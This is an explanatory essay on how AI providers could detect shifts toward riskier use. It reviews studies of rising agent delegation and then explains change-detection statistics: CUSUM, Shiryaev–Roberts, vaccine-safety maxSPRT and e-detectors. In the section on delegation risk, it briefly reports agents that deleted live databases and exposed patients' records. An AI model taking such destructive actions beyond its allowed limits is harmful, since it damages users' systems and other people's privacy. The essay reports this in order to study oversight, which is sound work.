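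The earlier evidence is mixed at best. *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, a post about OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, gives shares of 49% for asking, 40% for doing and 11% for expressing. The paper also found that asking had been growing faster than doing. OpenAI could easily show whether this trend has reversed, because its monthly sample is large enough that chance would normally move a 40% share by only about 0.3 percentage points.

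Even a complete series would miss much of the change, because OpenAI's data leave out enterprise accounts and Codex. If someone stops asking ChatGPT for pieces of code and has Codex build the whole program instead, they delegate more, but the measured share of "doing" falls.

Data from coding agents are more direct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the increase was in a small number of very long turns, and these became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

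Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. This looks like growing trust, although people who were willing to delegate from the start may be more likely to keep using the product.

Even if every user delegates more with experience, the average rate of delegation can fall when many new users join. Suppose new users delegate in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If new users then grow to three quarters of sessions, the overall rate drops to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. This mix effect may have contributed to the shorter turns after mid-January, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February.

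Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the clearest change in the kind of work, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, including deploying programs and configuring systems, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, where delegation is presumably greatest.

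In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked beyond a single company, collecting 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents. Stein separated tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, drove the growth.

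Stein measured use by downloads, with figures for 3,854 packages containing 42,498 tools, or about eleven tools each. A person who downloads a package may use only one of its tools, or none. People also don't need to download connections that are built into AI products. For example, developers published a tool connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI built similar connections into their own products the following year. If companies built in more of the tools for reading data than of those for taking action, the share of action tools among downloads would rise even if agents were doing the same things as before. That share rose from 27% to 65%, which is probably too large an increase for this to be the only cause.

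### Does more delegation mean more risk?

AI agents can do more harm when they can act as well as reason. Stein points out that a faulty agent limited to reasoning can mislead its user but can't act by itself, whereas agents with wider powers have already deleted live databases and exposed patients' records. A user who only receives advice can also reject it before anything happens.

Most delegated actions are mundane. Stein found that action tools mostly support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though payments are a fast-growing exception. Anthropic estimated that, of 998,481 actions sampled from its programming interface, 0.8% were irreversible and 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude made these estimates from what it could read in each request, so it may have missed checks that customers carried out elsewhere. The sample comes from a single period, so it doesn't show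 whether either figure is changing.

Whether use has drifted toward higher risk can depend on what the provider counts. Suppose an agent takes five actions per conversation, and 0.8% of its actions are irreversible. If the irreversible actions are spread at random, about 4% of conversations contain at least one. Later the agent takes 20 actions per conversation, and only 0.4% are irreversible. If these are also spread at random, about 8% of conversations now contain at least one, but a provider that tracked only the rate per action would see it halve and report an improvement.

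Oversight is harder to measure. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and takes this as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is reasonable, but new users approve each action in advance, so they can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often while making the same number of corrections. To find out whether people catch fewer mistakes when they delegate more, Anthropic would have to compare the mistakes that users missed, and none of these studies tracks the real-world results of the agents' actions.

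There is fairly good evidence that people now use agents for more consequential kinds of work, but not that the average conversation does more harm.

### What would show a change in users

| What rose | What else could explain it | What would help to isolate users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banned cyber accounts scored medium risk or higher | Choice of accounts, better detection, stronger models | The same detection and scoring applied to random samples of traffic from both halves |
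| Share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential | Different people leaving ratings, different replies from Claude | Random samples of all conversations each month, with users' messages judged separately from the replies |
| Shares of agents' work and tools that involve taking action | New users, tools moving into products, uncounted sessions | Counts of actions across all products, separated by how long each person has been a user |

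The cyber study needs the most additional work. Rescoring the same 832 accounts would correct for changes in the classifiers, but it would still miss attackers whom Anthropic failed to notice in early 2025. To find them, staff would have to run the later detection system on stored traffic from that period, if Anthropic still has it. They would also have to hold $V$ constant, for example by scoring every request as if the person had made it to the same model.

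The disempowerment study is closer to what a provider needs. Anthropic already has a random sample from December 2025, and a second random sample, scored by the same classifier, would remove the doubt about who leaves ratings. To tell whether a change comes from users or from the model, researchers could send a sample of users' opening requests from both periods to one fixed version of Claude and compare the replies. This would work less well for later messages, which depend on what the model has said.

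All of these studies analyzed past data, and none describes an alarm that went off while the change was happening. In the rated conversations, a rise from 3% to 3.5% from one month to the next would have been about four standard errors, so a monitor could have detected it quickly. But Sharma and colleagues published their findings in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase began, and the classifier they used didn't exist in June 2025. To raise an alarm that summer, Anthropic would have needed to already have a definition of the risk, a working classifier, several months of baseline data and a rule for how large a rise to act on.

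## How do classical change detectors limit false alarms?

Running an ordinary significance test on the flagged rate every day produces frequent false alarms. In such a test, the provider sets a threshold that chance alone would exceed on only 5% of days, and raises an alarm whenever the day's count exceeds it. If the days are independent, the chance of going 30 days without a false alarm is $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, so the provider has a 79% chance of at least one in a month. Over a year, it can expect about 18.

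Making each daily test stricter only delays false alarms. If each test has a 0.17% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 5% over 30 days and 46% over a year, and it keeps rising for as long as monitoring continues.

Testing all the data since launch together, instead of testing each day's data separately, doesn't solve the problem. False alarms come more slowly because each day's result resembles the last, but a test repeated forever at a fixed level will still eventually reject a true baseline. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Repeated testing of this kind remains common in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more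 data. Pooling also makes late changes harder to detect. After 100 normal days at the invented service, ten days with a flagged rate of 0.15% would raise the overall rate only from 0.10% to 0.1045%.

### From Wald's test to CUSUM

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test that allows for repeated checking. It compares two exact hypotheses, such as a flagged rate of $p_0 = 0.10\%$ and a flagged rate of $p_1 = 0.15\%$. Each conversation contributes a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable that conversation's label is under the second hypothesis than under the first:

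$$\ell = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} \approx +0.405 & \text{if the classifier flags it} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \approx -0.0005 & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

The test adds these up as the conversations arrive. It stops and accepts the higher rate if the sum reaches an upper threshold, or the lower rate if the sum falls to a lower threshold.

If the rate is 0.10%, the chance that the sum ever reaches an upper threshold $a$ is at most $e^{-a}$. A threshold of 3 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however often anyone checks the sum. The bound holds because the likelihood ratio, $e^{\text{sum}}$, averages 1 when the rate is 0.10%, so it can reach 20 in at most one run out of 20.

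Wald's test is also fast. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). With a 5% risk of each kind of error, Wald's test would detect the higher rate after about 26,000 conversations on average, while a test with a sample size fixed in advance would need about 54,000.

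But Wald's test assumes that one rate has applied from the start, whereas a monitor has to notice a change in the middle. On a normal day at the invented service, with 100 flags, the sum falls by about 9.5. After 100 normal days it stands at about −947. If the count then rises to 150 a day, the sum gains about 10.8 a day, so it needs 87 days just to get back to zero. (The lower threshold would have ended the test long before, on the first or second day.)

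E. S. Page fixed this in 1954 by not letting the sum go below zero. The result is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the log-likelihood ratio of conversation $n$, and the alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. During normal traffic $W_n$ keeps returning to zero, so there is almost no deficit to make up if a change comes on day 101. The procedure stores only one number, but it is equivalent to running a separate Wald test from every possible starting point and keeping the highest sum, with zero as the minimum.

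*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The rise isn't visible in a plot of the data, but CUSUM detected it 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts independently developed a similar method in the 1960s. It adds up the evidence from all the possible starting points instead of keeping only the best one. Writing $\Lambda_n = e^{\ell_n}$ for the likelihood ratio of conversation $n$, which is 1.5 for a flagged conversation and about 0.9995 for any other, the statistic is

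$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\Lambda_n, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

and the alarm goes off when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$. The 1 starts a new test at every conversation. A long quiet period shrinks the contributions of old starting points almost to nothing, but each new one begins at full weight, so a late change can still push the total up quickly.

This formula also guarantees an average of at least $A$ conversations before a false alarm. When nothing has changed, $\Lambda_n$ averages 1, so $R_n$ grows by an average of 1 per conversation. Its average value at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of conversations before that alarm, and this value is at least $A$ because the alarm only goes off once $R_n$ reaches $A$. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) uses the same argument for CUSUM. Since $e^{W_n}$ can't reach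 a high threshold before $R_n$ does, a CUSUM threshold of $b = \ln A$ gives the same guarantee.

### One false alarm a year, on average

The average run length, or ARL, is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. To average one false alarm a year, the invented service needs an ARL of 365 × 100,000, or 36.5 million conversations. It can get this by setting $A$ to 36.5 million, or $b$ to $\ln(36{,}500{,}000) \approx 17.4$.

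A detector with an ARL of one year can still raise a false alarm much sooner. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain that, for independent observations and a high threshold, the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution. With an ARL of one year, the chance of a false alarm is then about 8% in the first 30 days and 63% in the first year. They also caution that the average can mislead when the distribution has a different shape. A detector with an even chance of raising a false alarm immediately or after two years would also have an ARL of one year.

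The probability of false alarm, or PFA, is the chance that the alarm goes off before the real change happens. It depends on when changes happen as well as on the detector. Suppose a real change is equally likely to begin on any day and takes 100 days to arrive on average. A detector with an ARL of a year then has a PFA of about 22%. If changes take three years on average, the same detector has a PFA of 75%. Providers rarely know how often such changes happen, which is a good reason to set a target for the ARL instead of the PFA.

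After a false alarm, the provider resets the statistic to zero and continues monitoring. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that when a change comes only after many such restarts, Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay of any detector with the same average run length to false alarm (ARL). CUSUM has a shorter delay when the change comes early.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the worst time, after the least helpful data. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when $W_n$ is zero. Lorden showed that, among detectors with at least a given ARL, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay, apart from a fraction that vanishes as the ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting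 Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required ARL, provided the threshold gives exactly that ARL.

Both results assume that observations are independent and follow one known distribution before a sudden change and another known distribution after it. Conversations don't perfectly satisfy any of these assumptions. For example, the same person may start several in a row, and the provider doesn't know in advance how large a rise will be.

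### How long does detection take?

After the change, $W_n$ grows at a rate equal to the average value of $\ell$ under the new distribution. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which measures how quickly data from the new distribution become distinguishable from the old. For a flagged rate,

$$D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

The statistic has to climb from about zero to $\ln(\text{ARL})$, gaining $D$ per conversation, so

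$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D}$$

For a rise from 0.10% to 0.15%, $D$ is about 0.000108 per conversation. With one false alarm a year, the delay is 17.4 / 0.000108, or about 161,000 conversations. The invented service samples that many in 1.6 days.

The threshold grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little to the detection delay. Cutting them from one a year to one a decade raises the threshold by only 2.3 and the delay by about five hours.

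Rare risks cost much more. If both rates were a hundred times lower, so that the flagged rate rose from 0.001% to 0.0015%, $D$ would also be about a hundred times smaller and the delay would be about 161 days. In both cases the detector needs about 240 flagged conversations, but the sample now contains only one or two a day. Sampling 10 million conversations a day would bring the delay down to about two days. (It would be exactly 1.6 if the ARL were the same number of conversations, but a year now contains a hundred times as many.)

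These delays are longer than necessary because a CUSUM threshold of 17.4 is much stricter than the service needs. The threshold comes from a guarantee that counts every conversation as a separate chance to start a false alarm, although tests that begin a few conversations apart are nearly the same test. At the invented service, this threshold would produce about one false alarm in 12,000 years. A threshold of about 8.0 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year, and it cuts the average delay to about 66,000 conversations.

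| Change in flagged rate | Sampled per day | Delay from the formula | Delay with a threshold set for exactly one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% to 0.15% | 100,000 | 1.6 days | 0.7 days |
| 0.001% to 0.0015% | 100,000 | 161 days | 25 days |
| 0.001% to 0.0015% | 10 million | 2 days | 0.7 days |

Lorden's result still holds, but it describes the limit as the ARL grows with the two rates fixed, and for rare events one false alarm a year is far from that limit. The formula is still useful for comparing designs, but a provider should set its threshold by simulating normal traffic. It could also use Shiryaev–Roberts, for which the simple threshold is much less conservative. Setting $A$ to 36.5 million there would give about one false alarm every 14 months and a delay of roughly 70,000 conversations.

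To achieve the delays of less than a day, the provider has to classify conversations as they arrive instead of waiting for a daily count of flags.

### When the rise is smaller than planned

An alarm on any day with more than 130 flags is a form of Shewhart chart, which dates from factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Xie and colleagues note that it loses information by ignoring past observations, and this matters most when the change is small. If the count rises only to 110 a day, the daily limit would take about 36 days on average to detect the change. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 110, with the same false alarm rate, would take just under ten.

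This advantage depends on designing CUSUM for a rise of about the right size. The version designed for 150 a day has a break-even point of about 123. Below that, the unflagged conversations subtract more than the flagged ones add, so the statistic tends to fall even though the rate has gone up. With the threshold at 17.4, the results are poor:

| New daily count | Average delay, designed for 150 | Delay from the formula, designed for the actual rise |
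|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.6 days | 1.6 days |
| 130 | 6 days | 4 days |
| 120 | 40 days | 9 days |
| 110 | 15 years | 36 days |

Designing for too small a rise does less harm than designing for too large a one. A CUSUM designed for 120 a day would detect a jump to 150 in about 2.4 days instead of 1.6. The provider should therefore design for the smallest rise it would act on, which is the tolerance it had to choose anyway.

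Several CUSUMs can also run side by side. With three of them, designed for 110, 120 and 150 flags a day, raising each threshold by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, is enough to keep the same false-alarm guarantee. This would delay detection of a jump to 150 flags a day by two to three hours.

Xie and colleagues describe two more general remedies. The generalised likelihood ratio method finds the new rate that best fits the data since each possible starting point, and uses that rate in the sum. The mixture method averages the evidence over many possible new rates. Both usually need more memory and computation as the data accumulate, since neither reduces to a single running number in general. Looking back only over a fixed window limits the cost, but Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. (Their own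 method, the e-detector, drops several of the classical assumptions.)

### When the rise is gradual

New habits usually spread over weeks, so a sudden jump is often the wrong model for usage drift. Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that develop over time. When each observation has its own divergence $D_i$, the delay is approximately the first $n$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i \ge \ln(\text{ARL})$$

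where the count starts at the beginning of the change. For a sudden change every $D_i$ is the same, and this becomes the earlier formula.

Suppose the invented service's count rises by five a day, from 100 to 150 over ten days. The first day's conversations, with 105 flags, contribute only 0.12 towards the required 17.4. The seventh day's, with 135, contribute 5.5. The total reaches 17.4 early on the eighth day. This assumes a detector designed for a rise of this shape. An ordinary CUSUM designed for a jump to 150 gains nothing on average until the count passes 123, but it takes only about a day longer.

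Liang and colleagues also applied their method to monitoring a pandemic, where infections grow roughly exponentially at the start of a new wave, so the change keeps getting easier to detect. If a change instead fades, with the divergence shrinking in proportion to $1/n$, evidence accumulates so slowly that even a good detector performs badly.

A detector can also miss a gradual rise if the provider keeps updating the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days and the count goes up by one every two days. The baseline is then about eight flags below the current count. When the count reaches 150, the detector compares it with 142 and measures a rise of 6% instead of 50%. The provider can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline alongside the moving one.

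### Vaccine safety

Public health agencies have used sequential tests on rare events for about twenty years. The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organizations. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, it began in 1990 and added a system called rapid cycle analysis in 2005 to look for harmful effects while a new vaccine was still being rolled out. Its developers planned to test the data weekly, which raised the repeated-testing problem. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, they say they chose Wald's test partly because industry already used it for continuous monitoring.

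Wald's test needs an exact alternative, such as a doubling of risk, and nobody knows the size of an unexpected side effect. The Datalink therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which uses whichever increase best fits the data. If doctors would normally expect $\mu$ cases among the people vaccinated so far and have seen $c$, where $c$ is larger than $\mu$, the log-likelihood ratio for a count of rare events is

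$$c \ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c - \mu)$$

With 10 expected cases and 18 observed, the log-likelihood ratio is about 2.6, so the data are about 13 times as probable under the best-fitting increase as under no increase. Because the test estimates the increase from the same data, it needs a higher threshold than Wald's sequential test.

The expected number usually comes from background rates. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for example, describes monthly tests that compared illness after vaccination with the rates expected without it.

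Unlike an ARL, alpha is the total probability of a false signal over the whole period of surveillance. Investigators fix alpha and divide it among the tests. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that they divide it according to the share of the planned information that has arrived. If alpha were 5% and they used it in proportion to the data, they could use 1.25 percentage points by the time a quarter of the data had arrived. This suits a study with a planned end, but a provider that monitors its service indefinitely would eventually run out of alpha.

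The maxSPRT also assumes that any added risk is present from the first dose, so it has the same weakness as Wald's test when a change comes late. It would suit a provider that wants to know whether a new model has attracted riskier use from the day of its release. CUSUM is a better choice for a change that could begin at any time.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that Brown and colleagues tested the maxSPRT on six years of past data from about eight million members of US health plans. They looked for known side effects of five drugs, including the painkiller rofecoxib, and the test raised a signal for four. It raised none for two drugs included as negative controls. This is encouraging, though two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

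In an early trial at the Datalink, the developers tested whether their system could detect the known risks of an older whooping cough vaccine. They expected it to cause more seizures in children than its replacement, but the data seemed to show that it caused fewer. They found that recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data. No sequential test can correct for this kind of measurement drift, because the error limit holds only if the expected count is right.

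The limit can also fail if earlier records change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that methods of dividing up alpha usually assume that data used in one test will stay the same in later ones. A provider would break this assumption if it relabelled old conversations with a new classifier, or dropped those that users had deleted, and then continued the test without adjusting it.

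A small error in the baseline can make a sensitive detector raise false alarms much more often. If the normal count is 100 flags a day, the CUSUM that detects a rise to 110 in just under ten days raises a false alarm about once in nineteen months. If the normal count is really 105, the same CUSUM raises one about every 33 days.

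## What do anytime-valid methods add?

The CUSUM threshold of 8.0 comes from a model in which conversations are independent and the classifier normally flags exactly 0.10% of them. Real traffic may not meet these conditions. Anytime-valid methods rely on weaker assumptions, such as a flagged rate of at most 0.10%, and their guarantees hold no matter how often the provider checks the data or when it stops.

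### A bet against "no change"

The simplest way to explain these methods is as gambling, which is how Ramdas and colleagues present them. Suppose a gambler thinks the invented service's flagged rate has risen. Before each conversation, the gambler can buy a ticket for 1 unit of money. It pays 1.5 if the classifier flags the conversation and about 0.9995 if it doesn't. If the chance of a flag is $p$, the ticket's average payoff is

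$$1.5\,p + 0.9995\,(1-p) \approx 0.9995 + 0.5005\,p$$

At a rate of 0.10% this is 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate it is less than 1, so the bet is unfavourable. The gambler has an advantage only if the rate is above 0.10%.

An e-value is the payoff of such a bet. Formally, it is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. A large e-value is evidence of a change, because a gambler is unlikely to multiply their money many times on bets that are fair or worse.

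If the gambler starts with 1 unit and puts everything into the next ticket each time, the payoffs multiply. After $n$ conversations, of which the classifier has flagged $k$, the gambler has

$$E_n = 1.5^{k} \times 0.9995^{\,n-k}$$

These are the same likelihood ratios as in Wald's test, but the betting argument shows that they work for more than one baseline. The true rate can be anything up to 0.10%. It can also differ from one conversation to the next, as long as the chance of a flag, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 0.10%.

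$E_n$ is an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If nothing has changed, its average is at most 1 under any rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen so far. Such a rule is called a stopping time, and one example is "stop after the first day with 130 flags".

On a typical day with 100 flags, the gambler's money shrinks by a factor of about 13,000, even though its average stays at 1. The average stays there because a few extremely lucky runs of flags make the gambler very rich, which balances the many runs that end in near ruin.

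Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often the lucky runs happen. If nothing has changed, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches $1/\alpha$. The average amount at stopping is then at least $1/\alpha$ times the chance of reaching it. But the average can't be more than 1, so the chance can't be more than $\alpha$. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, the provider sounds the alarm when the gambler's money reaches 100 units.

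Some definitions of "no change" are too broad to test with a single bet. Suppose it means only that flags arrive in random order at some constant, unknown rate. A bet would have to be fair or unfavourable at every possible rate, and Ramdas and colleagues explain that no gambler who bets on each observation as it arrives can then expect to make money. One solution is to play a separate game against each possible rate and count only the worst result. That result never exceeds the result of the game against the true rate, so its average is also at most 1 at any stopping time. This makes it an e-process, even though no single gambler could have earned it.

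### Ranges that stay valid

Betting methods can also estimate the flagged rate. A 95% confidence sequence gives a range for the rate after every conversation, with at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is only guaranteed that chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance. If the provider recalculates the interval every day, it will eventually exclude the true rate on some day.

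To build a confidence sequence, the provider bets against each possible rate separately and drops a rate once the bet against it has grown to 20 times its starting stake. By Ville's inequality, the bet against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever growing that much.

Suppose the classifier flags 150 of the first 100,000 conversations. An ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.127% to 0.176%. If each bet spreads its money evenly over alternative rates between 0 and 1%, the confidence sequence gives a range of about 0.110% to 0.199%. If each bet instead spreads its money over every rate from 0 to 100%, most of it goes on rates that are far too high, and the range widens to between 0.0995% and 0.215%. That range includes the baseline, so the confidence sequence would not have detected the rise with those bets.

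### Why one bet isn't enough

If the invented service's flagged rate were 0.15% from the start, the gambler would have 100 units after about ten hours. But if the rise comes later, a single bet has the same weakness as Wald's test, because the gambler loses money before the rise. After 30 quiet days, the logarithm of the gambler's money is −284. Once the rate rises, the logarithm grows by about 10.8 a day, so it takes nearly 27 days to reach the threshold of $\ln 100$, or 4.6.

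The provider could start a new bet every morning, so that one would always have started within the past day. But each bet has up to a 1% chance of a false alarm, so 365 bets a year could produce three or four false alarms. The provider needs a rule that accounts for all the bets together.

Shin and colleagues designed the e-detector to do this. It is a running statistic $M_n$ that is never negative and that satisfies, when nothing has changed,

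$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$. An e-process may average at most 1, while an e-detector's allowance grows by 1 with each observation. The alarm goes off at the first time $N$ when $M_N \ge 1/\alpha$.

The proof that the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$ takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge \mathbb{E}[M_N] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of an e-detector, applied to $N$, and the second holds because the statistic is at least $1/\alpha$ when the alarm goes off. If the alarm has some chance of never going off, the average run length is infinite and the claim is still true. At the invented service, $1/\alpha$ is again 36.5 million.

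To build an e-detector, the gambler puts 1 unit into a new bet at every conversation and leaves the earlier bets running. After $\tau$ conversations the gambler has paid in $\tau$ units. None of the bets is favourable, so on average the gambler can't have more than $\tau$ units. With tickets that pay 1.5 or 0.9995, the total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Using the value of the most successful bet instead of the total gives CUSUM without the logarithms. This is also an e-detector, because one bet can't be worth more than all of them together.

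Losses from the quiet period hardly matter now. The bet that begins with the first conversation after the change would reach 36.5 million by itself in about 1.6 days. Bets that begin slightly earlier or later add to it, so the total reaches that level in about 0.7 days, compared with 27 days for the single bet that ran through the quiet period.

At the threshold $1/\alpha$, the total always raises the alarm at least as early as the best single bet, so Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the provider can't simulate normal traffic well enough to set a lower threshold for CUSUM. In their extreme example, every ticket returns exactly its price, so the total grows by 1 each time and eventually crosses any threshold, while the best single bet stays at 1.

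So far this mostly gives a new proof for old detectors. The advantage is that the ticket's payoff doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. Any payoff will do if its average, given the past, is at most 1 under everything that counts as "no change". Suppose the classifier gives each conversation a risk score $x$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and the average score is normally at most $m$. The provider can use the payoff

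$$L = 1 + \lambda\,(x - m)$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and $1/m$, sets the size of the bet. The average payoff is at most 1 whatever the distribution of the scores. With $m$ = 0.10%, $\lambda \approx 0.5005$ and scores of only 0 or 1, this is exactly the ticket that pays 1.5 or 0.9995.

Shin and colleagues tried this kind of bet on basketball results. Their only assumptions about the margins were that the Cleveland Cavaliers' average was originally no better than a one-point loss and that no game ended with a margin of more than 80 points. They set the method to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This shows that the method can detect a change without a detailed model, but the false alarm rate can't be tested on one team with a well-known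 turning point.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the idea to an uncertain baseline. The method keeps a separate Shiryaev–Roberts total for every baseline that the provider considers possible and uses the smallest total, so the alarm goes off only when none of the baselines fits the data.

### Never, or once a year on average?

An e-detector limits how often false alarms happen, but a provider that monitors for long enough will usually get one. A stricter rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show that the provider can get this guarantee by dividing a single unit of money among all possible starting points in advance, instead of adding a new unit each time. Ville's inequality then applies to the total.

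The shares have to add up to no more than 1, so bets that start later get less. In one scheme from *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, the share for a bet starting at conversation $s$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s\,(1+\ln s)^2}$$

After 30 quiet days at the invented service, a new bet starts with less than a billionth of a unit. Money in a winning bet grows exponentially, though, so the delay depends only on the logarithm of the starting amount. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, a rise to 0.15% on day 31 takes about 1.5 days to detect, compared with 0.7 days for the e-detector. After ten quiet years, detecting the same rise would take about two days.

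The stricter guarantee therefore adds little delay at this service, though the delay grows without limit as the quiet period gets longer. The guarantee also requires the flagged rate to stay at or below 0.10% for as long as the provider monitors. Few providers could promise that for ten years, so a limit on the average run length, with a baseline that staff review periodically, seems more realistic.

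### False alarms that come early

A long average run length doesn't by itself prevent a high chance of a false alarm on the first day, but an e-detector does. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved that if $T$ is the time of the alarm and $b$ is the threshold, then when nothing has changed,

$$\Pr(T \le \sigma) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{b}$$

for every stopping time $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the moment when somebody stops watching. With $b$ at 36.5 million, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/365 on the first day and at most 30/365, or 8.2%, in the first 30 days. The exponential approximation for classical detectors gives a similar figure, but this is a guarantee and needs no independence between conversations.

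Ramdas also proved the converse, that any alarm rule that satisfies the inequality for every $\sigma$ is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold of $b$. A provider that wants this guarantee therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors. The e-detector in the proof is not useful in practice, since it stays at 0 until the alarm and then jumps to $b$.

The inequality has to hold even for people who use the data to decide when to stop. In one of Ramdas's examples, $b$ is 10 and a coin toss at the start determines when the detector raises a false alarm. After heads, the alarm comes at a random time within the first five observations, and after tails it comes at the twentieth. The chance of an alarm by any fixed time $t$ is at most $t/10$. But someone who sees the coin can watch for five observations after heads and only one after tails. They watch for three observations on average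 and get a false alarm half the time, when the limit should be 30%. Something similar could happen at a company where staff pay more attention to a monitor when it looks likely to go off.

Rules that control only the average run length correspond to what Ramdas calls weak e-detectors, which satisfy the defining inequality only at the moments when they cross a threshold. Averaging detectors is the usual way to prepare for rises of different sizes. The average of two e-detectors is an e-detector, but the average of two weak ones may not even be a weak one. Suppose that, after a fair coin flip, one detector raises an alarm at observation 1 if the coin lands heads and at observation 7 if it lands tails, and another does the opposite. Each has an average run length of 4. If both jump from 0 to 4 at their alarms, their average is always 2 at the first observation, so a threshold of 2 always gives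 a false alarm there.

Allowing early false alarms can speed up detection of a change that is already present when monitoring begins. Ramdas describes a detector for bell-shaped data with an average run length of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation. If the average has already risen by one standard deviation when monitoring begins, this detector catches the change on the first observation 39% of the time, while no e-detector with a threshold of 100 can do so more than about 9% of the time. To compensate for its early risk, the detector must be less sensitive afterwards, and its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. A provider might accept that trade-off in the first hours after releasing a new model, but probably not for routine monitoring.

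### Which changes can a detector find?

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows which changes can be detected at all. The theorem assumes that observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. It also requires the chance of a false alarm by time $n$ to be at most $n$ divided by the target average run length.

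Detection is possible if there is a numbered list of tests, each on a fixed number of observations, and for every change of interest at least one of them is more likely to give a positive result after the change than under any distribution that counts as normal. For the flagged rate, it is enough to test whether the classifier flags the next conversation, because the chance of a flag is at most 0.10% in normal traffic and higher after any rise.

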